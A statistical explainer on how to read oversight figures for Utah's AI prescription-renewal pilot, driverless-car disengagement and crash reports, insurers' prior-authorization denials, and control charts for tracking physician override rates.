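### How 91% became 97%

The data sheet also gives a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician found appropriate. A second physician reviewed the case when the first asked for more information.

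This method could only raise the figure, because a second physician reviewed the cases that the first had questioned but not the ones that the first had approved. If the second physician had decided by coin toss, about half of the 9% would have become approvals and the figure would have been 95.5%.

Second physicians approved about two thirds of the questioned renewals, which is evidence that some first reviewers were too strict. But that rate is well below the 91% approval rate for recommended renewals overall, so the questioned cases were probably more doubtful than the others.

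To find out whether first reviewers were also too lenient, a second physician would have to judge a random sample of all recommended renewals. Here are two invented results for a sample of 200, both of which fit the published percentages:

| | Second physician equally strict | Second physician more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 170 | 180 |
| First approves, second objects | 12 | 2 |
| First objects, second approves | 12 | 12 |
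| Both object | 6 | 6 |
| At least one approves | 97% | 97% |
| Both approve | 85% | 90% |
| Physicians agree with each other | 88% | 93% |

Utah's procedure covers only the 18 renewals the first physician objected to, so it can't distinguish between the two columns. In the first column, the second physician clears 12 of those but also objects to 12 that the first physician let through. Counting only the changes in the system's favour gives 97%, and counting only those against it gives 85%.

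The 97% figure has another weakness. Fierce Healthcare reports that the physicians judged renewal appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered", but the first physician had asked for information that the system had not gathered. If the missing information was a recent kidney test, reviewing the same file again can't show what the test would have found.

### Agreement between physicians as a yardstick

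In its slides for the medical board, the state also says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The comparison would be useful if the state measured both rates on the same cases, because physicians differ in their judgments and no system could agree with all of them. The slides give neither rate and do not describe the method.

The second reviews of questioned renewals can't support the statement. The two physicians agreed in only about a third of those cases, but the company had selected the cases because one physician had already objected. Comparing that figure with the system's 91% would make almost any software look better than physicians.

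A fair test would need two physicians to do separate, blinded reviews of the same random sample of requests, including escalations. Analysts could then compare how often the system agrees with each physician with how often the physicians agree with each other.

In the first column of the table, the system agrees with the first physician in 91% of cases and the two physicians agree in 88%, so the statement would hold. In the second column, the physicians agree in 93%, and the system falls slightly short. With 200 cases, the 95% interval for the system's rate minus the physicians' would be about −1 to +7 points in the first column and −5 to +1 points in the second, which could rule out a large gap but not a small one. The sample would also need to include escalated cases, where the system agreed with physicians only 69% of the time.

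Even a good result would not show that the system is safe. If physicians agreed with each other only 70% of the time, a system could meet the standard by agreeing with them 70% of the time. Rare errors also barely change the agreement rate. Suppose 5 of 720 recommended renewals are dangerous, and careful physicians would stop 4 of them while hurried physicians would stop none. The agreement rates for the two groups would differ by only 0.6 percentage points, although that difference represents four patients at risk.

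Physicians and software can also make the same mistake because they lack the same facts. Surescripts mainly shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might add, including kidney tests, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. If a physician approves a renewal without those records, the log counts the physician's agreement with the system as a success.

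The Office answers that many human prescribers work with no more information than the AI system. Pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from dispensing records, telehealth physicians often lack a patient's earlier records, and busy clinics approve refills in batches. The Office also concedes that pharmacists and emergency physicians have other information, such as what they learn from talking to patients face to face or examining them, and that missing records matter most in long-term disease, which is what the pilot covers. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or see a physician by video, and recording the reason if they decline.

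### Who reviewed the cases and what harms they found

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Nothing published suggests that they approved renewals improperly, but their employer benefits when they agree with its system. Under the revised rule, a medication group also needs 250 filled prescriptions to reach phase two, so a physician who holds a renewal to ask for a blood test slows its progress.

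The company also rated the risk of disagreements between its system and physicians on a previously published scale. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is somewhat reassuring about those cases, but the page doesn't give the number in each category, and a dangerous renewal that both the system and the physician approved would not have been rated.

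According to the same page, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any "serious safety incidents". By then the Office had received two monthly reports. Some patients would still have been taking their first 90-day supply, and the company has to report only the harms it learns of. Without a patient count or a description of the follow-up, nobody outside the pilot can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of serious harm. Physicians had also checked every renewal before it went out, so the absence of reported harm doesn't show how safe the system would be without that check.

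The Office mentions one third-party test, in which the testers tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorization.

Doctronic's best-known figure, 99.2% agreement with clinicians, comes from an earlier study of a different task. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) traces it to a July 2025 preprint by the founders and other researchers, who compared the system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The top diagnosis matched in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. The diagnoses therefore differed in about 95 visits and the plans in only 4, so in at least 91 visits the plans counted as aligned despite different diagnoses. That may be reasonable for minor illnesses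 with similar treatments, but the 99.2% figure is little evidence of whether a patient who has taken a blood thinner for a year should continue.

### The physicians' objections

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April 2026. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without these checks can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

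The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. It noted that it could change or cancel the pilot if the system did not meet safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine agreement rates and escalation figures as they came in.

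The reply was reasonable for phase one, provided the physicians review carefully. But the board was mostly concerned about renewals that no physician checks first, which come later. The figures the state offered can't resolve that concern because they don't show what the physicians missed.

The board had some effect on the drug list. Its chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. By October, the company could no longer renew flecainide or butalbital, a headache drug. The memorandum also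 shows why the board was worried. In it, the Office defended the list by saying it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposed laboratory tests for several drugs still on it.

In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to work independently, and warned of automation bias among reviewers. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence and a way to report harms and near misses. It also wanted evaluators to check whether the system misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse, which an overall agreement rate can't show. It considered the physicians' requests for more information a reason to keep them involved.

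### Independent review and the October pilots

The state has responded to part of this criticism. Its slides list an independent evaluation and outside validation of the company's data, and the Office says it audits key figures itself, starting with safety. It has also set up a working group with the medical board. In July, Doctronic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. No results from the independent evaluation or those studies seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the May figures remain the main public evidence.

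On 5 October, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will prescribe creams and gels for acne, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor physiotherapy. According to FOX 13, outside evaluators will assess whether products meet the state's standards of evidence, what benefit to expect and how they might fail. The evaluators include Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center and Vega Health, whose chief executive, Mark Sendak, also sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group. The state still decides which companies may take part. Evaluating a product before it enters a pilot is useful, but it doesn't replace blinded re-review of the decisions the product then makes.

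The Nolla agreement is a clear improvement on Doctronic's. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two physicians review every prescription in the first phase, so a second opinion can count for or against the system. The system must reach 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", which are cases it must pass to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, although acne creams carry less risk than many drugs on Doctronic's list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) mentions only one physician per prescription, but adds that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews.

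To meet its threshold, Legion's system can have at most four disagreements with reviewers in 250 requests. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass by luck about 13% of the time, and any system would pass if the reviewers approved everything. It becomes more important that reviewers have no stake in the result as the threshold gets stricter.

### The same figures on one panel

A committee could see most of this on a single page. The panel below follows requests from the system's decision to the physicians' responses. A flow diagram could show the same steps. The counts assume 250 requests because the accounts of the data sheet give only percentages. The real panel should use the actual numbers.

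**Doctronic renewals in Utah, first five months, physician approval required before issue**

| Step | Illustrative count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests decided by the system | 250 | | |
| System recommended renewal | 180 of 250 | 72% | 66–77% |
| First physician approved | 164 of 180 | 91% | 86–95% |
| First physician wanted more information | 16 of 180 | 9% | 5–14% |
| Second physician approved a questioned renewal | 11 of 16 | 69% | 41–89% |
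| System escalated the request | 70 of 250 | 28% | 23–34% |
| Physician found the escalation appropriate | 48 of 70 | 69% | 56–79% |
| Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 22 of 70 | 31% | 21–44% |
| Patient received the drug | Not published | | |
| Patient came to harm | No serious incident reported in about the first three months | | |

*Reviewers: physicians working for Doctronic. A second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The intervals treat every request as independent, so they are too narrow if many patients made several requests.*

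The panel leaves out the 97%, since the row for second physicians contains the same information without the one-sided rule. It should also list what the state has yet to publish:

- the number of requests and patients, and how many people dropped out before the system reached a decision
- results for each medication group, especially blood thinners
- how long physicians spent on each case, and which records they could see
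- how many approved renewals a second, independent physician would have questioned
- how many patients someone contacted after the renewal, and when
- whether the state has extended the agreement, whose first term ended in October 2026

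## Public reporting of driverless-car takeovers and insurance denials

Utah's agreement rates come from one pilot in its first year. California published a comparable figure for self-driving cars for about a decade and abolished it in 2026. That year, US health insurers had to start publishing how often they refuse to cover treatment and how often they reverse a refusal on appeal. In both cases, companies count their own decisions, and regulators, customers and journalists judge the companies by the published figures.

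### California's disengagement reports

Companies that test self-driving cars in California start with a test driver behind the wheel who can take over at any moment. Until this year, these companies had to report their test miles and "disengagements" annually. The regulation defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. For cars without a driver, it meant switching the system off to protect the occupants or the public.

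Under California's old rule, companies had to report a takeover that safety required, such as swerving around a cyclist, but not one made to park for lunch. For the many cases in between, they had to decide whether safety had required the takeover. When the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the rule, it described it more broadly in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies could easily count differently under these two readings, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) observed that they did.

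Companies and the press divided miles driven by disengagements to get a single score. Alphabet's Waymo announced that it had improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in 2018. Automotive Fleet reported a ranking for that year with Waymo first and Apple last. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog also used the score, pointing out that Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

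The choice of roads alone can produce differences that large. Suppose two companies use identical software that needs a takeover every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 500 miles downtown. The company that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs will report about 3,400 miles per takeover, while the one that does 90% downtown will report about 550.

Instructions to test drivers matter as much. Suppose two companies each test a car for 100,000 miles, and each car meets 100 doubtful situations. Without intervention, it would handle 98 of them and crash in the other two. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. They take over 100 times, nobody crashes, and the company scores 1,000 miles per disengagement. The second company's drivers wait until they are sure there is a problem. They take over ten times, prevent one of the crashes and are too late for the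 other. Their company scores 10,000, ten times better, although its testing was more dangerous.

A disengagement count, like an override rate, depends on both the machine's errors and the human's readiness to step in. Publishing the count gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers, but nobody could have found out from the reports whether any company did so.

The reports also left out most of the driving the public cares about, because they covered only vehicles with testing permits. Those vehicles drove about 4.5 million miles in the year to November 2024, 88% of them with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). They drove more than 9 million miles the following year (California DMV, 2026). Neither figure includes Waymo's paid rides.

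### The figures that replaced disengagements

The state adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, as announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They end disengagement reporting, so the February release was probably the last for a full year. The DMV agreed with the industry that many disengagements happen for routine reasons and say little about safety. Companies now have to report:

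- system failures during tests with a driver, if the driver took over because of a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably
- immobilizations, when a driverless car gets stuck and needs human help to move
- hard braking, meaning a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more
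- miles driven in autonomous mode, separately for tests with and without a driver.

Companies had 120 days from the effective date to start reporting, a deadline that would have fallen in late August if these sections took effect on adoption. They must use standard templates with defined fields and units. They must also explain the cause of each system failure in language a non-technical person can understand, which should help lay overseers more than a score does.

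The new failure count still requires judgment about what counts as a malfunction. If every sensor works but the software misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver takes over, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The count would then omit the kind of error that a safety regulator most needs to know about.

Hard braking is more objective, because a computer can apply the definition to the vehicle's data. The DMV set the speed threshold at 35 mph because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and it wanted to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres. But in a study of Waymo's driverless crashes, 31 of the 64 that a person would plausibly have reported to the police happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, which the braking data will not cover. A low count is also not always good, because a hard stop can be the right response to a child in the road.

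### Crash reports and Waymo's dashboard

Crashes are harder to overlook than takeovers, and the police may record them independently. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes if automated driving was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, any physical contact counted as a crash. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies have had to report less severe crashes only if the property damage reaches a set minimum. They must still report any crash in which, for instance, an airbag deploys or a car hits a pedestrian. The most severe crashes must be reported within five days and the others monthly (NHTSA).

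Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions 797 federally reported crashes involving Waymo cars in six months. Calculating a crash rate from that count requires the miles driven, which companies don't have to give to NHTSA. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

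On its public safety dashboard, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in five urban areas. The rates below are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. The counts follow from Waymo's rates and percentages:

| Crash outcome | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 180 | about 1,020 |
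| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 | about 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 | about 58 |

The human rates come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the injury row, it also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%.

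An independent study supports the direction of these figures. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 covered only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed duplicates and updates. They excluded incidents that were off public roads, were not real crashes or happened with the automation off. Of the remaining 736 incidents with usable descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% to the police.

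In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

The estimated difference in safety depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Their rate also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, and they did not add unreported crashes or give extra weight to busy streets. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by Waymo's method, and about 76% fewer by the method of Teoh and colleagues. Even the comparison least favorable to Waymo, which mixes the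 methods by setting Waymo's own count of its injury crashes against the lower human rate, shows 47% fewer. A lay reader can be fairly confident that these cars crash less than the average driver on such streets, but not that the difference is exactly 82%.

Critics also question the comparison with human drivers. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Infobae reports the objection that the average human also drives an older car, so the gap may largely reflect automatic emergency braking. The Waymo vehicle was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, so fewer people could be hurt. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregated safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

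The dashboard can also hide recent changes in safety because it combines all miles since the service began. Waymo drove about 50 million of its 271 million miles between April and June 2026. If a faulty update had doubled the injury rate in those three months, the headline reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Overseers who need to notice a bad update should ask for separate figures for each quarter and software version.

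### How many miles are enough

In 2016, the mileage required was the main obstacle to showing that driverless cars were safe. About 1.09 people then died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, published that year by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

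Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but that target applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and the national rate also includes rural roads and freeways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company still hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Injuries are far more common, so evidence about them builds up faster. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where 1,020 were expected, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance. It had three serious crashes, so the true reduction in those could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

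### What health insurers must publish

Many American health insurers require prior authorization, meaning they won't pay for a treatment unless they approve it in advance. A 2024 rule from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) required many of them to post their prior authorization figures for 2025 by 31 March 2026. The rule covers Medicare Advantage (the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people), Medicaid (for people on low incomes), and plans sold on the federal marketplace.

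Insurers must publish the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage approved after appeal, and average and median response times. They report most of these figures separately for urgent and other requests. The figures exclude drugs. The counts behind the percentages are optional, though CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* strongly recommends including them and gives the expected denominators.

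KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures of the largest insurers. KFF is an independent health policy organisation. For non-urgent requests in 2025, it found:

| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
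| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Older reporting requirements provide the missing counts for Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

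The 7.7% and 12% denial rates were calculated differently, so the rise does not prove that insurers became stricter in 2025. The newer analysis covers only six Medicare Advantage insurers, separates out non-urgent requests, and weights each insurer by its number of members instead of requests. Insurers that receive few requests per member tend to deny a larger share, so weighting by members raises the average.

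### The denials nobody appealed

Insurers overturned about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9% of all denials, and about 3.6 million were never appealed. The 80.7% covers only appealed denials, so it does not show that insurers wrongly denied four out of five requests. The American College of Osteopathic Internists came close to that conclusion in its *Call to Action* (2026), which states that "A majority (80.7%) of denials were overturned on appeal" before adding that only 11.5% were appealed.

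Nobody knows how those 3.6 million would have fared, and they outweigh everything else:

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that an appeal would reverse | All reversible denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 million | 9% |
| 10% | 0.7 million | 18% |
| 40% | 1.8 million | 45% |
| 80.7%, as among appeals | 3.3 million | 81% |

Appealed denials are a selected sample, like the reviewed cases in verification bias. A doctor is more likely to appeal if the patient clearly qualifies or the treatment is important, and less likely if a cheaper alternative would work. The true share among all denials is therefore probably below 81%. But patients also give up for reasons unrelated to the merits. KFF describes appeals as complicated and time-consuming, and a very sick patient may lack the time or strength to pursue one.

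The overturn rate is still concerning. About 380,000 requests were fully or partly approved only after an appeal, and some of those patients waited for care they needed. If an appeal would have reversed one in ten of the other denials, another 360,000 people went without something their insurer would have covered. A regulator could estimate the actual share by having independent clinicians review a random sample of unappealed denials. If they found that 10% of 400 deserved approval, the 95% interval would be about 7% to 13%, which would rule out most of the rates in the table.

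Some reversed denials may have been correct on the information available at the time, because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked required documents. Insurers can point to this and to their approval of more than 90% of requests. Patient advocates can answer that a missing form delays treatment as much as a wrong judgment does. Both could be right about different cases, but the published figures do not include the reasons for denial or the type of treatment. About two thirds of people on Medicare told KFF that delays and denials by insurers are a major problem. In June 2025, a group of insurers pledged to simplify the process and to answer more requests immediately by 2027.

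The figures also don't separate automated decisions from human ones, because CMS's template has no field for this. They therefore can't show whether software denies more requests than people do, or whether its denials are overturned more often on appeal. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Plans would still have to say whether a denial drafted by software and signed by a human counts as a human decision.

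### Better figures without better decisions

The denial rate depends heavily on how many requests an insurer demands in the first place. These are KFF's figures for four Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Denial rate | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevance Health | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
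| UnitedHealth Group | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate is three times Elevance's, but members of the two insurers received denials equally often. An insurer could lower its rate by requiring approval for routine treatments that it always allows, but this would only add paperwork. Some insurers instead exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, which is called gold carding. This saves those doctors and their patients time, but it removes easy approvals from the count and makes the insurer look stricter.

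The overturn rate can mislead in the same way. An insurer can lower it by rejecting more appeals, whether or not they have merit. Medicare Advantage plans must send every denial they uphold to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this requirement may make them review appeals more carefully. If so, their high overturn rate partly reflects a better appeals process. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 51.0%, but readers can't tell from those rates alone which insurer treated its members more fairly.

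A measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it, a general problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. This can happen without anyone lying, but some companies do withhold information. Teoh and colleagues describe how Cruise, a robotaxi company, did not fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA imposed a consent order in 2024. Companies also black out parts of nearly all crash descriptions in the federal database, and sometimes the entire text.

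Common definitions remove some of this freedom. In April, CMS (2026) proposed requiring insurers to publish counts as well as percentages, including the number of denials they upheld on appeal. An insurer can now report that it approved 0% of appeals without disclosing whether it rejected them all or received none. IIHS wants NHTSA to make every driverless-car company disclose its miles, and according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. Such a rule poses little risk to a company with good results and would matter most for companies that now publish nothing.

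Records written by someone other than the company are a stronger safeguard. Waymo's serious-injury figures, for instance, rely partly on police reports. Under California's new rules, police officers can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so someone outside the company decides what counts as a violation. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it as a priority. Because the DMV gets these notices through the company, it should periodically compare them with police records.

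## Experiments on charts and on human reviewers

Independent records make a published figure more trustworthy, but a committee can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct figure. Researchers have studied this by showing people the same data in different displays and comparing their answers. They have also tested how seeing an AI's answer affects the people who check its work. The decision log includes those reviewers' responses.

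### Building a control chart

Suppose physicians review 200 of the prescription system's approvals each week and override 8% of them on average, or 16. Even if nothing changes, some weeks will bring 12 overrides and others 20. A control chart shows how much of this variation to expect from chance. Its centre line is the average, and its limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below it:

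standard deviation = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) = 1.9 percentage points

limits = 8% ± 3 × 1.9 points, or about 2% and 14%

If one week brings 22 overrides, or 11%, a manager may want an explanation because the rate is more than a third above average. But chance alone produces a rate at least that high in about four weeks of every year, so there is probably nothing special to find in that week's cases. The week would need 28 overrides to cross the upper limit. In a stable system, a point falls outside the limits only about once in six years.

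Limits at two standard deviations would catch more real changes but would also produce two or three false alarms a year. The limits also depend on the number of reviews. With 50 reviews a week instead of 200, the upper limit would be nearly 20% and there would be no lower limit, because even a week without overrides could be due to chance.

A funnel chart applies the same idea to many hospitals at once. It orders them by number of cases, and the limits narrow from left to right because larger hospitals' rates vary less by chance.

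### Red, amber and green

In *An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards*, nine of ten hospital patient-safety dashboards used colours to mark good and bad performance, and only two fully defined their measures.

Suppose a dashboard shows override rates up to 8% in green, rates above 8% and up to 10% in amber, and higher rates in red. The system above, with a steady average of 8%, would get about 30 green weeks, 16 amber and 6 red a year. Chance alone would produce these differences, although the colours make it look as if the good and bad weeks have different causes.

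A manager who responds to each red week will also seem to succeed, because the following week will be green or amber 88% of the time whatever the manager does. The response can make matters worse, for instance if physicians become stricter after every red week and relax after every green one, so that the rate swings more than before.

Unlike control limits, colours show whether a result met its target. If a stable system often misses a target that matters to patients, the committee should change how the whole system works. Looking for what went wrong in the latest red week would waste time.

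### Tests with students and hospital staff

In *The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers*, Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev (2017) tested whether limits help people read charts. They showed invented hospital data to 170 students at the University of Warwick and to 47 decision-makers at one British hospital trust, mostly senior doctors and managers. The students compared 15 hospitals using either a funnel chart or a ranked league table, then looked at a line chart of one hospital's emergency waiting times over 12 months, either with or without limits. The hospital staff saw only line charts.

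| Correct answers | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Students: which hospitals differ by more than chance? | 51% | 1% |
| Students: which of two hospitals would see you sooner? | 43% | 49% |
| Students: does any month differ by more than chance? | 64% | 13% |
| Students: should the hospital investigate? | 56% | 48% |
| Hospital staff: does any month differ by more than chance? | 63% | 4% |
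| Hospital staff: what does the chart recommend? | 79% | 9% |
| Hospital staff: would you investigate? | 68% | 39% |

The control limits greatly helped the students find unusual results, although only 16% of them had known about control charts. But the limits made no significant difference to the students' decisions. Schmidtke and colleagues suspect that people replaced the statistical question with an easier one, such as whether they would feel more comfortable in a large hospital.

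The hospital staff seem to have made better decisions with limits, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the last row. The percentages in that row correspond to about 16 of 24 people with limits and 9 of 23 without, and the same statistical test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The limits had a clearer effect on indecision. Nine of the 23 staff without limits said they didn't know whether they would investigate, compared with one of the 24 who had them.

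Limits also made it slightly harder to read simple facts from the charts. When asked for the month with the longest or shortest waits, students with a plain line chart answered correctly at least 96% of the time, compared with 88% to 93% for students whose chart had limits.

In *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (2004), board members looked at three sets of death rates from different health-care providers. Schmidtke and colleagues report that members shown league tables recommended an average of 7.0 investigations in total, while those shown funnel charts recommended 1.7.

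Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, repeated the comparison with 221 decision-makers in Swedish health care, who judged 12 to 16 hospitals on each of four measures of cancer care. They could choose to do nothing, ask for more information or intervene. People with league tables proposed action in 44% of cases and people with funnel plots in 21%. The funnel-plot group's actions were more appropriate on average, but that group also failed more often to act when it should have. A committee that oversees prescriptions might reasonably choose limits narrower than three standard deviations, because overlooking a dangerous change could do far more harm than an unnecessary call to the supplier.

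Some evidence suggests that control charts also improve care. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, mention two randomised trials in which hospitals reduced infections or surgical complications. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* reports that, in the surgical trial, the rate of major complications within 30 days was 0.9 percentage points lower with charts (95% interval, 0.4 to 1.4). As that review's title indicates, the hospitals also had trained local staff to lead the work, so the charts may not account for the whole reduction. The evidence on infections is less consistent. In the trial described in the 2017 paper, wards with charts improved more than others, but the difference was not significant.

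### Changes that the limits miss

Limits wide enough to prevent false alarms also delay real ones. If the true override rate rises from 8% to 11% and stays there, the weekly rate will cross the upper limit only about one week in nine, so the first alarm will take about nine weeks on average. Analysts therefore also look for patterns. Schmidtke and colleagues list common rules, including six or more consecutive points on the same side of the median and five or more consecutive rises or falls. After a lasting rise to 11%, the first six weekly rates have about an even chance of all being above 8%.

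*Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* notes that without limits or rules, readers tend to fix on the most recent and most extreme points. A slow decline has neither a striking last point nor an extreme one. Suppose the override rate falls from 8% to 5% over six months because physicians are checking less. Even at 5%, only about 3% of weeks would fall below the lower limit. If staff recalculate the limits from recent weeks, the centre line will follow the decline and hide it. Such a decline is a realistic danger, since the software reviewers described earlier roughly halved their requests for corrections within months.

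A cumulative sum chart is better at showing small, lasting changes because it adds up the differences between observed and expected counts. If physicians average 13 overrides a week instead of the expected 16, the total reaches about −30 after ten weeks, which chance would rarely produce. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* warns that hospitals must adjust such charts for differences between patients. For the prescription system, the expected count should be higher in a week with many complicated renewals.

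A control chart cannot show that a system was bad from the start, because the chart's limits are calculated from the system's own results. An expert in Relias Media's *Control charts* gives the example of a hospital that aims for a caesarean rate of 12% but has a steady rate of 28% to 30%, which the chart would show as a stable process. Similarly, a steady override rate of 8% could come from physicians who have missed most errors since the first week.

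Comparing a clinic with others might reveal a bad starting level, but it also affects how readers judge the clinic. Webeck and Nicholson-Crotty gave professional managers the same performance figure and told some of them that it was poor relative to other organisations. Those managers rated the organisation's overall performance significantly lower. For a clinic, a lower rating is sensible only if the other clinics treat similar patients and count overrides in the same way.

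### Counts, pictures and axes

Committees also have to judge risks, such as how often an alert is right. Take the model described earlier that flags patients who may deteriorate. A supplier might say that 2% of patients deteriorate and that the model flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. To find the chance that a flagged patient will deteriorate, the reader has to calculate:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 14%

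Many people would guess a figure close to 80%. Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts of people, as in the earlier description of this model, so the reader only has to notice that 16 of 114 alerts are right. An icon array shows this as a grid of 114 small figures, 16 of them in a darker colour.

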